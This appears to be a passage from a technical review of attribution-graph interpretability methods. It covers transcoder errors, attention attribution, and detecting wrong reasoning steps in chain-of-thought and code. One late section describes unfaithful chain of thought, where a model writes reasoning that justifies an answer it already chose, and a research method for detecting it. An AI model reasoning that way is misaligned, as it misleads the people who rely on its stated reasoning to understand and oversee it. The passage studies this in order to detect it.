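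A stricter comparison keeps the name and changes only what follows it. Two prompts could begin with the same words about an obscure person and then ask different questions, one of which the model answers correctly. Attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so the question can't affect the computation at the name. The error vectors there are therefore identical in both graphs and can't be a sign that the model processed the name abnormally when it failed. Any difference in error must come from the later tokens or from how strongly the same error vectors affect later nodes.

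Another test is to use a transcoder with a larger dictionary. If the original transcoder lacked a feature, the larger one might include it, and the error share on the failing prompt should then fall towards that of the correct one. This test takes a lot of compute. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cut the unexplained variance by about 11%. At that rate, halving it would take roughly 76 times as many features, although they tested only a fourfold range. If the error share stayed high, the result would also be hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on what reconstruction errors contain.

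### What reconstruction errors contain

Engels and colleagues studied this in sparse autoencoders for the residual stream, not in transcoders. They ran autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 token positions and fit a linear map to predict each error vector from the activation the autoencoder was reconstructing. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. It would have predicted almost none if the errors had been random noise. The length of the error vector was even easier to predict.

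They then split each error into a linear part, which the map predicted, and a nonlinear part, which it missed. The linear part shrank as autoencoders grew, which fits the idea that it contains features the smaller ones had not yet learned. In the middle layers, with the number of active features fixed, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as autoencoders grew. When they trained a new autoencoder on each part, the nonlinear one left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear one, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. So the nonlinear part probably contains fewer unlearned features, though the differences are modest.

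Restoring either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error to the model improved its predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so a researcher can't dismiss error nodes as noise that has no effect on the model.

Larger autoencoders also reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly as smaller ones did. Multiplying a small autoencoder's errors by a constant predicted much of the variation in a large one's. This limits what the larger-dictionary test can show. If more features remove the extra error on the failing prompt, poor coverage is the likely explanation. If the extra error persists, the model may have done something abnormal, or the input may be one that dictionaries of any practical size reconstruct badly. These findings come from autoencoders, and transcoders could behave differently because they have to approximate a computation as well as represent its result.

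Engels and colleagues also tried to predict errors from the autoencoder outputs of earlier components. For one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, each component predicted 6–10% of the total error. This suggests that researchers might eventually trace a small part of an error node to its causes, but most of it would remain unexplained.

### Exchanging error vectors

The tests so far concern where the error comes from. Whether it contributed to the wrong answer is a separate matter, and exchanging error vectors between prompts could help to settle it. At each matched layer and position, a researcher would run the model on the correct prompt and add

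$$\Delta = e_{\text{f}} - e_{\text{c}}$$

to the MLP output, where f marks the failing prompt and c the correct one. Adding this difference leaves the features' contribution as it was and replaces only the part that the transcoder missed. If the model now makes the mistake, the error vectors carry something that can cause it. If the answer stays correct, the larger error share may have little to do with the failure. The opposite exchange, from the correct prompt to the failing one, tests whether the original errors can restore the right answer.

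The exchange needs a control, because combining one prompt's errors with another's features puts the model in an unusual state. Random vectors of the same length are a poor control. Engels and colleagues describe how autoencoder errors at first seemed to damage a model's predictions much more than random vectors did, but later work found no such effect when the comparison vectors were differences between two real activations. A fairer control would be to exchange errors between two prompts that the model gets right.

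An exchange that reproduces the mistake doesn't prove that the computation was abnormal. If the transcoder has no feature for an obscure person, the errors at the name may contain everything that identifies that person. Moving them into a prompt about someone famous could then produce a wrong answer simply by changing who the prompt is about, so the result needs to be interpreted alongside the control for rarity. These tests are inferred from how the method constructs its graphs, not taken from a published comparison of correct and failing prompts. Without them, it is more cautious to assume that a larger error share on a rare or oddly written prompt reflects poor coverage.

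### What the graph leaves out about attention

Error nodes appear in the graph, but the reasons for an attention pattern don't, because the local replacement model fixes each pattern at its recorded value.

For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered the choices (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model correctly answered B. The graph traced back from that answer contains a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", features that promote saying "B", and a direct edge from the letter in the prompt, but none of these explains how the model knew that 1945 was right.

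If the model had wrongly answered C, the graph traced from that answer would probably have the same form, with a feature for tokens that follow "(c)", features that promote "C" and an edge from the letter C. Someone comparing the two graphs would see that the model copied a different letter, which was already clear from the answers. Neither graph would include the decision that went wrong.

Splitting an edge's change into the parts due to activation and weight can at least show that attention is responsible. Suppose a feature for the letter B has an activation of 3.0 on both a correct and a failing version of the question, but its weight to the "B" output falls from 0.6 to 0.1 because the model attends to it less. The edge falls from 1.8 to 0.3, and the whole change of −1.5 comes from the weight. If normalisation has hardly changed, the cause lies in attention, but the researcher can't trace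 it any further in the graph.

The features that guide the choice may still be active. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and interventions showed that they were crucial to the answer. If such features work mainly by drawing attention to an option, they have few strong paths to the output in a graph with fixed attention, so pruning is likely to remove them. A researcher should therefore compare the activations of all features on the options, even those that seem to have no influence. Interventions on these features also have to let attention patterns change, since fixed patterns would block the features' effect on attention.

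### Attributing attention to pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), published four months after the original method, describes a way to explain where a model attends. Each attention head computes a score for every pair of positions. In each pair, information may move from the key position to the query position. For each query position, the softmax function then turns the scores for all the key positions into attention weights that sum to 1.

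Before softmax, the score depends on the two residual streams, $x_q$ and $x_k$, in a simple way:

$$S = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ is part of the model and doesn't change between prompts. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each residual stream as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the product gives

$$S = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms that involve a bias or an error}$$

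where $i$ runs over the features at the query position and $j$ over those at the key position, $a$ is a feature's activation and $v$ its decoder vector. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and together the terms add up exactly to the score. If a query feature with activation 2 and a key feature with activation 3 have a weight of 0.5, the pair adds 3.0 to the score. It adds nothing if either feature is inactive.

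The researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. With transcoders, an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing autoencoder features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each route then passes through at most one head, so they can calculate how much each head contributed to the edge. However, edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the original prompt. The researchers had also tried two kinds of learned features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up across the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

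### What the attention scores revealed

On the World War II question, a small group of attention heads carried the information about option B. Their attention scores were high because of the correct-answer features at the key position. Part of the score came from a bias at the query position, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Features indicating that the model has to give a multiple-choice answer strengthened this tendency. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the correct-answer features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed.

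This suggests that when a model picks the wrong option, the correct-answer features might be active on that option, or they might be active on the right one without the heads responding to them. The first would be a failure to recognise the answer and the second a failure to use it, but the original graphs could look the same in both cases. The new method explained the attention pattern, but it was harder to find out why the features were active on 1945. They received input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features on the question itself, though error nodes hid the details of what came from the question.

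Another example compares two prompts directly. Haiku answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when "red" replaces "yellow". A feature for plausible properties was active on the first prompt and one for contradictory statements on the second. Both received strong input from the word "banana", but differences between the features at that word did not explain the different results. The results differed because different attention heads carried the information. Concordance heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and discordance heads did so when it didn't. The pairing of yellow and banana features raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered those of the discordance heads, while the pairing of red and banana features had the opposite effects.

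On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues suppressed a feature for yellow and added one for red, but only in the input to these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to no. Changing a no to a yes took stronger interventions. The same heads also seemed to distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. The model answers both banana prompts correctly, so comparing them shows how it tells true statements from false ones but doesn't explain a failure. But an ordinary graph combines all the heads into a single edge, so it would have shown similar sources leading to opposite conclusions.

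A third example shows why interventions on attention can give weak results. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that the name was copied from earlier in the text. The attention scores show that the heads attended to the name partly because of features for names of aunts and uncles. Removing these features from the scores stopped the model from repeating the name, but the researchers had to change 3–10% of all the heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to the name, later ones compensate. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect. A researcher who alters a single head on a failing prompt and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that the head was irrelevant.

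### What remains unexplained

The method explains attention scores, but the model uses attention weights, each of which depends on the scores at all key positions. Suppose options A, B and C have scores of 1, 3 and 1 on a correct prompt. Considering only these three positions, softmax gives B a weight of 0.79. If C's score rises to 3 on a failing prompt, B's weight falls to 0.47 although its own score is unchanged. Comparing only B's scores would show no difference between the prompts. A researcher has to compare the scores for every position that gained or lost attention, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important ones.

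The number of feature pairs is another difficulty. A hundred active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs for every head, and many pairs can contribute at once. For example, when the aunt in the story was called Mary Sue, features for "Mary" and features for names of aunts and uncles contributed separately to the same scores. Information about word order can also affect attention without appearing in the features, and the researchers did not determine its role in the Aunt Sally example.

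A single behavior may also be spread over several attention heads, none of which makes sense alone. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* by replacing attention layers with sparse components, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)* announced graphs built with such components for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs have separate nodes for attention and list the feature pairs behind each one. The learned attention components can also have reconstruction errors, so researchers using these graphs need to recheck the error share.

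*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that it uses fewer attention connections. After this training, in a graph for the opposite of "large", 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the output "small" passed through five attention components in late layers, all of which moved information between the same two positions. The same analysis of the original model gave a much more complicated circuit. Further training may change which prompts the model gets wrong, so a researcher studying a failure would first have to confirm that it still occurs.

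*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds, without a trained dictionary, the directions that an attention head matches between query and key positions. The method could help with rare names and unusual text, where an autoencoder is most likely to lack the relevant features.

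## Correct and incorrect reasoning steps compared in bulk

A single contrast pair can suggest why one answer failed, but it can't show whether other failures have the same cause. Researchers have therefore built graphs for thousands of correct and incorrect reasoning steps and looked for properties that separate the two groups. Because nodes rarely correspond across steps, they reduce each graph to a fixed list of statistics, such as its number of nodes and the average activation of its features, and train a classifier to predict from this list whether the step is correct.

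The list leaves out what each feature stands for. If a multiplication feature has activation 9 and an addition feature has activation 3, their mean is 6 and their maximum is 9. Swapping the activations would change neither value, although the model might then write a different step. A successful classifier shows that the graphs contain information about mistakes, but someone still has to identify that information.

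### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

The main study of this kind is *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, released in October 2025 and revised in February 2026. It introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) and tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model solved problems by chain of thought, writing out its reasoning in steps before giving an answer.

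The model performed three tasks. In the arithmetic task, it evaluated expressions made of single-digit numbers with 3 to 10 additions, subtractions and multiplications. In the Boolean task, it evaluated similar expressions built from "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not". The third was GSM8K, a standard set of school math word problems.

The researchers used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to label each step as correct or incorrect. For the arithmetic and Boolean tasks, they also prompted the original model after each step to write out what remained of the expression, and a program checked whether that expression still had the right value. They kept a step only if both checks gave the same label. GSM8K steps are in ordinary language, which a program can't evaluate, so those labels came from the larger model alone.

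Four of the researchers also labelled about 700 arithmetic and Boolean steps by hand. They agreed with the judge on 84.1% of them, which sounds high, but Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.26:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two figures imply a $p_e$ of about 0.79, because two people who both mark nearly every step as correct will usually agree by chance. Most of the disagreements concerned steps that followed an earlier mistake, where a calculation can be right but start from a wrong number. The researchers discarded everything after the first mistake in each answer, so the final labels are probably better than the kappa suggests.

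They trained a transcoder for each of the model's 32 layers, with 131,072 features per layer, of which only the 128 most active on each token are kept. For each step they built one graph with the circuit-tracer library, limited it to 4,096 feature nodes, and pruned it at the usual threshold of 80%. They then computed three families of statistics:

- Global statistics include the number of active features, the number of nodes left after pruning, the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy of the output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.
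- Node statistics describe the activations and influence of the nodes, including the influence of error nodes, and count how many features lie in each layer.
- Topological statistics describe the shape of the graph. They include its density (the share of possible edges that are present), how many separate pieces it has, whether a few nodes act as hubs, and the shortest path from a prompt token to the output.

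The classifier was a gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

### What the scores mean

The study's main measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is a perfect ranking.

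A detector's usefulness depends on how rare mistakes are. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) reflects this rarity, unlike the AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the detector flags. The AUPR is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. For a random ranking, it is about equal to the error rate.

Suppose a detector ranks ten steps, two of them wrong, and puts the wrong ones in first and fourth place. It orders 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a wrong and a correct step properly, so the AUROC is 87.5%. The precision is 1/1 at the first mistake and 2/4 at the second, which gives an AUPR of 75%. If each correct step is replaced with 100 similar ones, the AUROC is still 87.5%. But 200 correct steps now come before the second mistake, so the precision there falls to 2/202 and the AUPR to about 50%.

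The table gives both measures for CRV and for the best competing method on each, in percent:

| Task | Steps that are wrong | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best baseline | AUPR, CRV | AUPR, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2 | 92.47 | 76.45 | 28.92 | 5.59 |
| Boolean | 0.2 | 75.87 | 58.81 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | 6.6 | 70.17 | 62.55 | 14.3 | 10.80 |

CRV is ahead on all three datasets, but by very different amounts. Its AUPR is about 24 times the error rate on arithmetic, 5 times on Boolean expressions and twice on GSM8K. Even the arithmetic classifier has to flag 37% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the mistakes. Out of 10,000 steps, it would flag about 114 of the 120 wrong ones and about 3,660 correct ones, so only 3% of its warnings would be right.

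The Boolean results also rest on few mistakes. About 250 of the 126,624 steps (0.2%) were wrong, and about 50 of those, a fifth, were in the test set. Replacing gradient boosting with a random forest, which also uses decision trees, lowered the Boolean AUROC from 75.87% to 61.71% but raised the AUPR from 0.97% to 4.49%. The choice of classifier mattered less on the other two tasks. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted statistics, reached 89.5% on arithmetic and 73.8% on GSM8K, where it did better than gradient boosting.

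### One task's mistakes don't look like another's

If mistakes had a common signature in the graphs, a classifier trained on one task should find them in another. The researchers tried every combination, with these AUROC results:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
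| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

The Boolean and arithmetic tasks overlap somewhat, but transfer to and from GSM8K is poor. In the two cases with values below 50%, the classifier tended to give correct steps higher error scores than incorrect ones. A classifier trained on all the tasks did well on arithmetic and GSM8K but lost more than ten points on Boolean expressions.

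The researchers conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. This is plausible, but we would also expect weak transfer between tasks if each classifier had learned some incidental property of its own task, such as which operations are hard or how long the error-prone steps tend to be.

The researchers also projected the statistics into two dimensions. The incorrect steps lay inside the spread of the correct ones, and part of the plane, which they call a "zone of computational integrity", contained only correct steps. They suggest that many mistakes are near misses. The zone may mean less than its name implies, because GSM8K has about 14 correct steps for every incorrect one, and the larger group would cover more of the plane even if both came from the same distribution. The graph of a mistaken step usually has statistics that many correct steps share, so an unusual density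 or node count in the failing graph of a contrast pair is weak evidence about that failure.

### After the mistake

A graph traces one token, and the choice of token affects what the classifier can detect. In the main results, the researchers took each graph at the last token of the finished step. If the model has just written "7 * 14 = 98" when it should have added first, the graph explains the token after "98", probably a line break or the number of the next step. By then the mistake is already in the model's input.

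The classifier may therefore be detecting how the model responds to a wrong statement rather than how it came to write one. The researchers suggest that the evidence of a failure is fully formed only at the end of the step, which fits either explanation. One could test which is right by inserting mistakes into the text by hand. If the classifier flagged these as readily as the model's own mistakes, it would be detecting the model's response to wrong statements.

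The researchers also tried graphs taken at the end of the previous step, before the mistake. The AUROC fell from 92.47% to 85.95% on arithmetic and from 75.87% to 68.66% on Boolean expressions, but stayed level on GSM8K (70.17% and 70.32%). They describe the later graphs as clearly better, although the earlier ones did better on four of the nine measurements, including the AUPR on both Boolean expressions and GSM8K. So much of the signal is present before the model writes anything wrong. That part can't be a response to the mistake, but it could reflect how difficult the coming step is.

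In the example, the mistake begins where the model writes "Multiply" instead of "Add", but neither graph traces that token. A graph of the difference between those two logits would show what favoured one over the other. Taking graphs at a fixed place in every step allows 155,434 arithmetic steps to be processed automatically, but it misses this more informative target.

### Confidence, length and position

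A classifier could also predict mistakes from properties that have little to do with how the model reasons, such as its confidence. The global statistics include the top token's probability and the output's entropy, which can both be measured without a graph. On arithmetic, these two measures alone give AUROCs of 61.87% and 60.03%. Removing all the global statistics lowered CRV's arithmetic score from 92.47% to 89.62%, so output confidence can't account for most of that score. Removing the node statistics instead lowered it to 88.31%, and removing the topological statistics, which describe the graph's shape, lowered it to 90.89%. The three families evidently carry much of the same information, and the topological statistics add the least, even though the graph's shape gives the method its appeal.

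Length is harder to rule out. Each transcoder keeps 128 features per token, and there are 32 layers, so about 4,096 features are active at every token. The total number of active features is therefore close to 4,096 times the number of tokens. The researchers singled out this total as one of five highly predictive statistics on GSM8K, but with these transcoders it mostly reflects text length. Length also affects which features appear in the graph, because graphs are limited to 4,096 nodes. For a text of 150 tokens, that is under 1% of the active features.

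The model's final answers were right for 94.83% of arithmetic expressions with 3 operators and 52.8% of those with 10. This difference in difficulty can't fully explain CRV's results, because CRV still beat the baselines in separate tests on expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators. But steps within a single answer also differ in length and position, and these tests don't control for that.

The researchers discarded everything after the first incorrect step in an answer, so every incorrect step is the last one kept from its answer. The classifier can't see where they made the cut, so this alone doesn't reveal which steps are incorrect. Position helps only if mistakes are more common at some points than at others, which they almost certainly are. Under the judge's instructions for GSM8K, introductory phrases count as correct, and these mostly come at the start.

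Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, trained linear classifiers to identify a step's number from this same model's hidden states (the residual stream at a given layer) just before the step began. The classifiers identified the first step with over 99% accuracy at every layer and also did well on later steps. Information about position is therefore available throughout the network, and graph statistics could easily reflect it.

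None of the study's baselines is a classifier given only the number of tokens, the step number and the type of operation, which would show how much of CRV's score such properties explain. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) included similar baselines for the much longer reasoning of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A classifier trained on the models' hidden states predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 81%. One that used eleven properties of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and where the answer appeared, reached 78% for the smaller model and 77% for the larger.

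Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, meaning that hardly any fresh continuation from there or from any later point reached the right answer. No single classifier on hidden states located this step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the text. Transcoder activations did somewhat better at telling whether the model had failed because the problem was beyond it from the start or because of a step partway through. They beat the best baseline without hidden states by 4.9 points for the smaller model and 5.5 for the larger. The study did not test CRV, and short arithmetic steps may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that the gain over surface properties could be a few points, whereas CRV leads its own baselines on arithmetic by 16.

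### How strong were the baselines?

CRV's advantage also depends on the methods it was compared with. Most of these are fixed formulas that need no training, such as the model's confidence in its next token. The exceptions were two probes, small classifiers trained on the average hidden state of each step. They did little better than chance, with an AUROC between 52.91% and 56.02% across the three tasks.

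That is surprisingly low. On the same model and the same GSM8K problems, Sun and colleagues used logistic regression on hidden states to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Classifiers that used the state just before the answer had an average AUROC of 81% across layers. Adding the change from the last step raised the average to 83%, with a peak of 87% in layer 29. Classifiers that used only the first steps reached 61% to 63%.

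Sun and colleagues predicted whether the final answer was wrong, while the CRV study predicted whether each step was wrong. Sun and colleagues' task was probably easier, because a mistake anywhere in the solution can make the final answer wrong, and about a quarter of the model's GSM8K answers were wrong, compared with 6.6% of the individual steps. Even so, the CRV probes may have been weak. The researchers chose the best layer for each probe on a small validation set, and for the Boolean and GSM8K tasks they chose layer 0, the token embeddings. The model has not computed anything at that layer, so a probe can learn only which tokens a step contains. With so few mistakes in the data, the choice of layer may have been close to arbitrary.

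If better probes matched CRV, the graphs might still help explain mistakes, but there would be no evidence that an attribution graph contains more information about correctness than the activations it comes from. The fairest comparison would use the same steps and labels for both methods, a properly tuned probe, and a data split that keeps all steps from a problem together in either the training set or the test set. Subhnil and colleagues split their data this way. The CRV study describes its split of the arithmetic and Boolean data only as random.

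### Two repaired calculations

The researchers also used their graphs to correct two mistakes. In one case, the model had to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)), which is 147. It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied before adding 7, writing 7 \* 14 = 98 and then 98 + 7 = 105. CRV flagged the second step. The classifier's most important statistics indicated an unusually high activation in a late layer, and the researchers found a very active feature in the graph's last layer that they associated with multiplication.

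They ran the model again up to the mistake and set this feature to zero. The model now wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 \* 21 = 147.

The second expression was (-(5+(4\*9))), which equals −41. The model correctly reached 36 and then 41, but treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and wrote −1 − 41 = −42. This time the researchers concluded that a multiplication signal was missing. They amplified a multiplication feature just before the mistaken step, and the model wrote −1 \* 41 = −41.

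In both cases, changing one feature was enough to change the answer. The feature's role is less clear. A feature in the last layer has no later layers to affect, so it changes only the logits at its own position. Setting it to zero probably lowered the logit of "Multiply" until "Add" became more likely, and the model continued correctly from there. That would correct one word choice without showing why the model had mishandled the brackets, an error that must have arisen in earlier layers or through attention.

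Because the feature is in the last layer, it influences only the next token. A graph taken at the end of the mistaken step therefore can't contain an edge from this feature to the word "Multiply" several tokens earlier. Showing that edge would require another graph, traced from "Multiply".

Several controls would strengthen the case. The researchers could forbid the word "Multiply" at that point and see whether the model recovers just as well. They could suppress other features that are equally active. They could also suppress the original feature in expressions where multiplication is the correct next step. If the feature promotes multiplication in general, this should cause new mistakes. The repaired calculation includes a multiplication in its third step, so either the researchers had lifted the suppression by then or the model can multiply without the feature.

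The study presents its two cases as a proof of concept and gives no success rate, so it's unclear how many attempts failed. If a researcher tried 10 features on each of 20 mistakes, and each attempt had a 5% chance of fixing the answer by accident, about 10 attempts would succeed even if the graphs were no help in choosing features. Two examples can't support a general claim the way Hanna and Ameisen's test of noun features does, because that test used many failed prompts and had random features as a control.

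### CodeCircuit

*CodeCircuit*, from February 2026, applies the same approach to computer programs. It shares a lead author with the CRV study, so it is more an extension of that work than an independent check. The researchers asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B to solve short programming problems in Python, Java and C++, and built a graph for each line of code. GPT-4o labelled the lines as right or wrong.

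| Language | Lines that are wrong | AUROC, CodeCircuit | AUROC, best baseline | AUPR, CodeCircuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18.4 | 79.89 | 51.42 | 54.77 |
| Java | 38.3 | 68.06 | 57.52 | 56.83 |
| C++ | 33.2 | 72.21 | 59.07 | 64.55 |

The AUPR values are higher than CRV's mainly because mistakes are much more common here. AUPR is about 3 times the error rate for Python, 1.5 times for Java and twice for C++. The baselines are all fixed formulas, so the comparison is between a classifier trained on labelled examples of the task and untrained methods.

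The labels raise a more specific problem. GPT-4o's instructions were that once a line violates the requirements of the task, every line after it counts as wrong too. Later lines are therefore more likely to have the label "wrong", whatever the model was doing when it wrote them. Suppose that each line has a 5% chance of introducing the first violation. Then the probability that line $i$ is labelled wrong is

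$$P_i = 1 - 0.95^{\,i}$$

which is 5% for the first line and 40% for the tenth. Someone who knew only the line number, and ranked later lines as more likely to be wrong, would achieve an AUROC of about 68% on programs of 10 lines and 75% on programs of 30 lines.

*CodeCircuit* reports a similar rise. For Python, its AUROC increased from about 80% to nearly 92% as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. The researchers attribute this to richer internal activity in longer programs. The invented 5% doesn't reproduce scores that high, so line number may explain only part of the result, but a classifier could easily detect it. The total number of active features, which grows with the text, again differs between right and wrong lines, by 0.498 standard deviations. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, that statistic alone would give an AUROC of about 64%.

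Transfer between languages was modest. A classifier trained on Python reached 62.15% on Java and 57.10% on C++. One trained on Java reached 55.42% on Python and 59.33% on C++, and one trained on C++ reached 53.18% on Python and 58.74% on Java. The researchers see evidence of universal patterns because all six results beat the model's confidence in its next token, which scored between 51.25% and 56.29%. But the margins are 2 to 6 points, and the problems were the same in all three languages, which should make transfer easier. Weak transfer also counts somewhat against line number as the main explanation, because the relation between line number and correctness should hold in every language. However, the statistics that track line number may scale differently in each language, since a line of C++ and a line of Python can differ in length.

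### The error-to-feature ratio

*CodeCircuit* also proposes a statistic for how much of a graph the features leave unexplained. The error-to-feature ratio divides the total strength of all edges from error nodes by the total strength of all edges from features:

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{u \in \text{errors}} \sum_{v} |A_{u\to v}|}{\sum_{u \in \text{features}} \sum_{v} |A_{u\to v}|}$$

In the earlier example with tokens P and Q, the only edge from an error node has a strength of 1.0 and the only edge from a feature has a strength of 2.0, so the ratio is 0.5, while the error share is 0.25. The two measures differ because the ratio leaves out the edges from tokens and counts every edge equally, even one into a feature that hardly affects the output.

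The researchers interpret a high ratio as a sign that the model relies on opaque heuristics and is more likely to be wrong. As with any measure of error, a high ratio could equally mean that the transcoder covers the text poorly. The researchers don't test the ratio separately, and the full list of the classifier's inputs includes the total and average influence of the error nodes but not the ratio. It is therefore unknown how well the ratio predicts mistakes.

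### Repairing a binary search

*CodeCircuit* also reports a repair. The task was to find where a number belongs in a sorted list. The model wrote a binary search, which keeps two bounds, `low` and `high`, and repeatedly checks the item midway between them. When that item was too large, the model set `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`.

This program can run forever with the loop condition the model had chosen, `low <= high`. For example, given the list [5] and the number 3, both bounds start at 0, so the middle is also 0. The item there, 5, is too large, so the program sets `high` to 0, where it already was, and the loop repeats. If the program set `high` to `mid - 1` instead, `high` would become −1, the loop would end and the program would correctly return 0.

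The classifier flagged the line. In the graph, the researchers found a middle-layer feature that they interpreted as a "greedy matching" heuristic. When they set it to zero, the model wrote `high = mid - 1`. They mention that amplifying variable-binding features also corrected some mistakes, but they don't report how often.

The faulty line, `high = mid`, is correct in another common version of binary search, where the loop runs only while `low < high`. The feature might promote that version, and suppressing it would then move the model from one familiar pattern to another. Running the same intervention on a program with the `low < high` condition would test this. If the model then wrote `mid - 1` where `mid` was right, the feature would have little to do with errors as such. The two programs would also form a much closer contrast pair than any two lines in the classifier's training data,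 because both continue from `high = mid` and differ in whether a minus sign should follow.

### Comparing graphs with the stated reasoning

A chain of thought can be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, for example by justifying an answer the model had already chosen. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to look for it, assuming that the internal computation and the written steps should diverge when the reasoning is unfaithful.

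They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the transcoders from the CRV study, available on Hugging Face. Graphs for long answers take a lot of memory, so they first selected a few tokens in each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different choice would have changed the rest of the sentence or what came after it. They built a small graph around these tokens and used a neural network to turn it into a vector. They computed a second vector for the same sentence by averaging the model's hidden states in one middle layer.

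This gives two sequences of vectors for each answer, one from the graphs and one from the hidden states. The researchers linked the sentences within each sequence by order and similarity, then computed a distance $s$ that grows when matching sentences have different vectors or different links. They trained the system with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\; m-s)$$

where $y$ is 1 for an unfaithful answer and 0 for a faithful one, and $m$ is a fixed margin. Training thus pulls the distance towards zero for faithful answers and pushes it above $m$ for unfaithful ones.

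On four sets of questions with human labels, the method was the most accurate of those tested, scoring between 69% and 78%. The researchers also ran CRV's statistics and classifier on the same task, which is the closest thing to an independent test of CRV's approach. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four sets and reached 68% and 63% on the others, compared with 78% and 77% for the new method. These figures concern faithfulness, so they neither confirm nor contradict CRV's results on incorrect steps.

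The distance is less direct evidence of a mismatch than its name suggests. Both sequences come from the model's own activations, and the second contains what the model computed while writing each sentence, along with what the sentence says. The loss also makes the distance large for answers that people have labelled unfaithful, whatever distinguishes those answers. The annotators based those labels on visible signs in the text because they couldn't observe how the model reached its answer.

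Shen and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed parts of the system, including the network that encodes the graphs and the rules for choosing tokens. They did not test replacing the graphs with a second set of hidden states, which would show whether tracing the edges contributes anything that the activations alone do not. Like CRV, the method transferred unevenly between subjects. A detector trained on factual questions kept about 90% of the usual F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on logic puzzles, while most transfers to or from algebra problems kept less than half.

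## Whether a difference between graphs is a difference in the model

Every attribution graph describes a local replacement model, not the original model. If the graphs for two prompts differ, their local replacement models differ, but showing that the original model also worked differently on the two prompts requires further evidence.

The exact match between the replacement model's outputs and the original model's is not evidence that the two use the same mechanisms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error nodes add back whatever the transcoders miss. Even if a transcoder always output zero, the outputs would still match exactly, since the error term would then equal the whole MLP output.

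Even a transcoder with no error could reach the right output by a different method from the model's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, since different algorithms can put a list in the same order. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls matching outputs a behavioural criterion, which can't distinguish mechanisms that behave alike in every test.

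Each prompt has its own local replacement model, which complicates comparisons between prompts. If such a model is like a Taylor approximation, its edges are like the slope of a curve at one point. The curve $y = x^2$ has a slope of 2 at $x = 1$ and 6 at $x = 3$, although one rule produces both. Two graphs can likewise have different edges because the same mechanism received different inputs. They can also differ because the transcoder represents similar activity with different features on each prompt. Someone studying a failure has to rule out both explanations before concluding that the model used a different mechanism.

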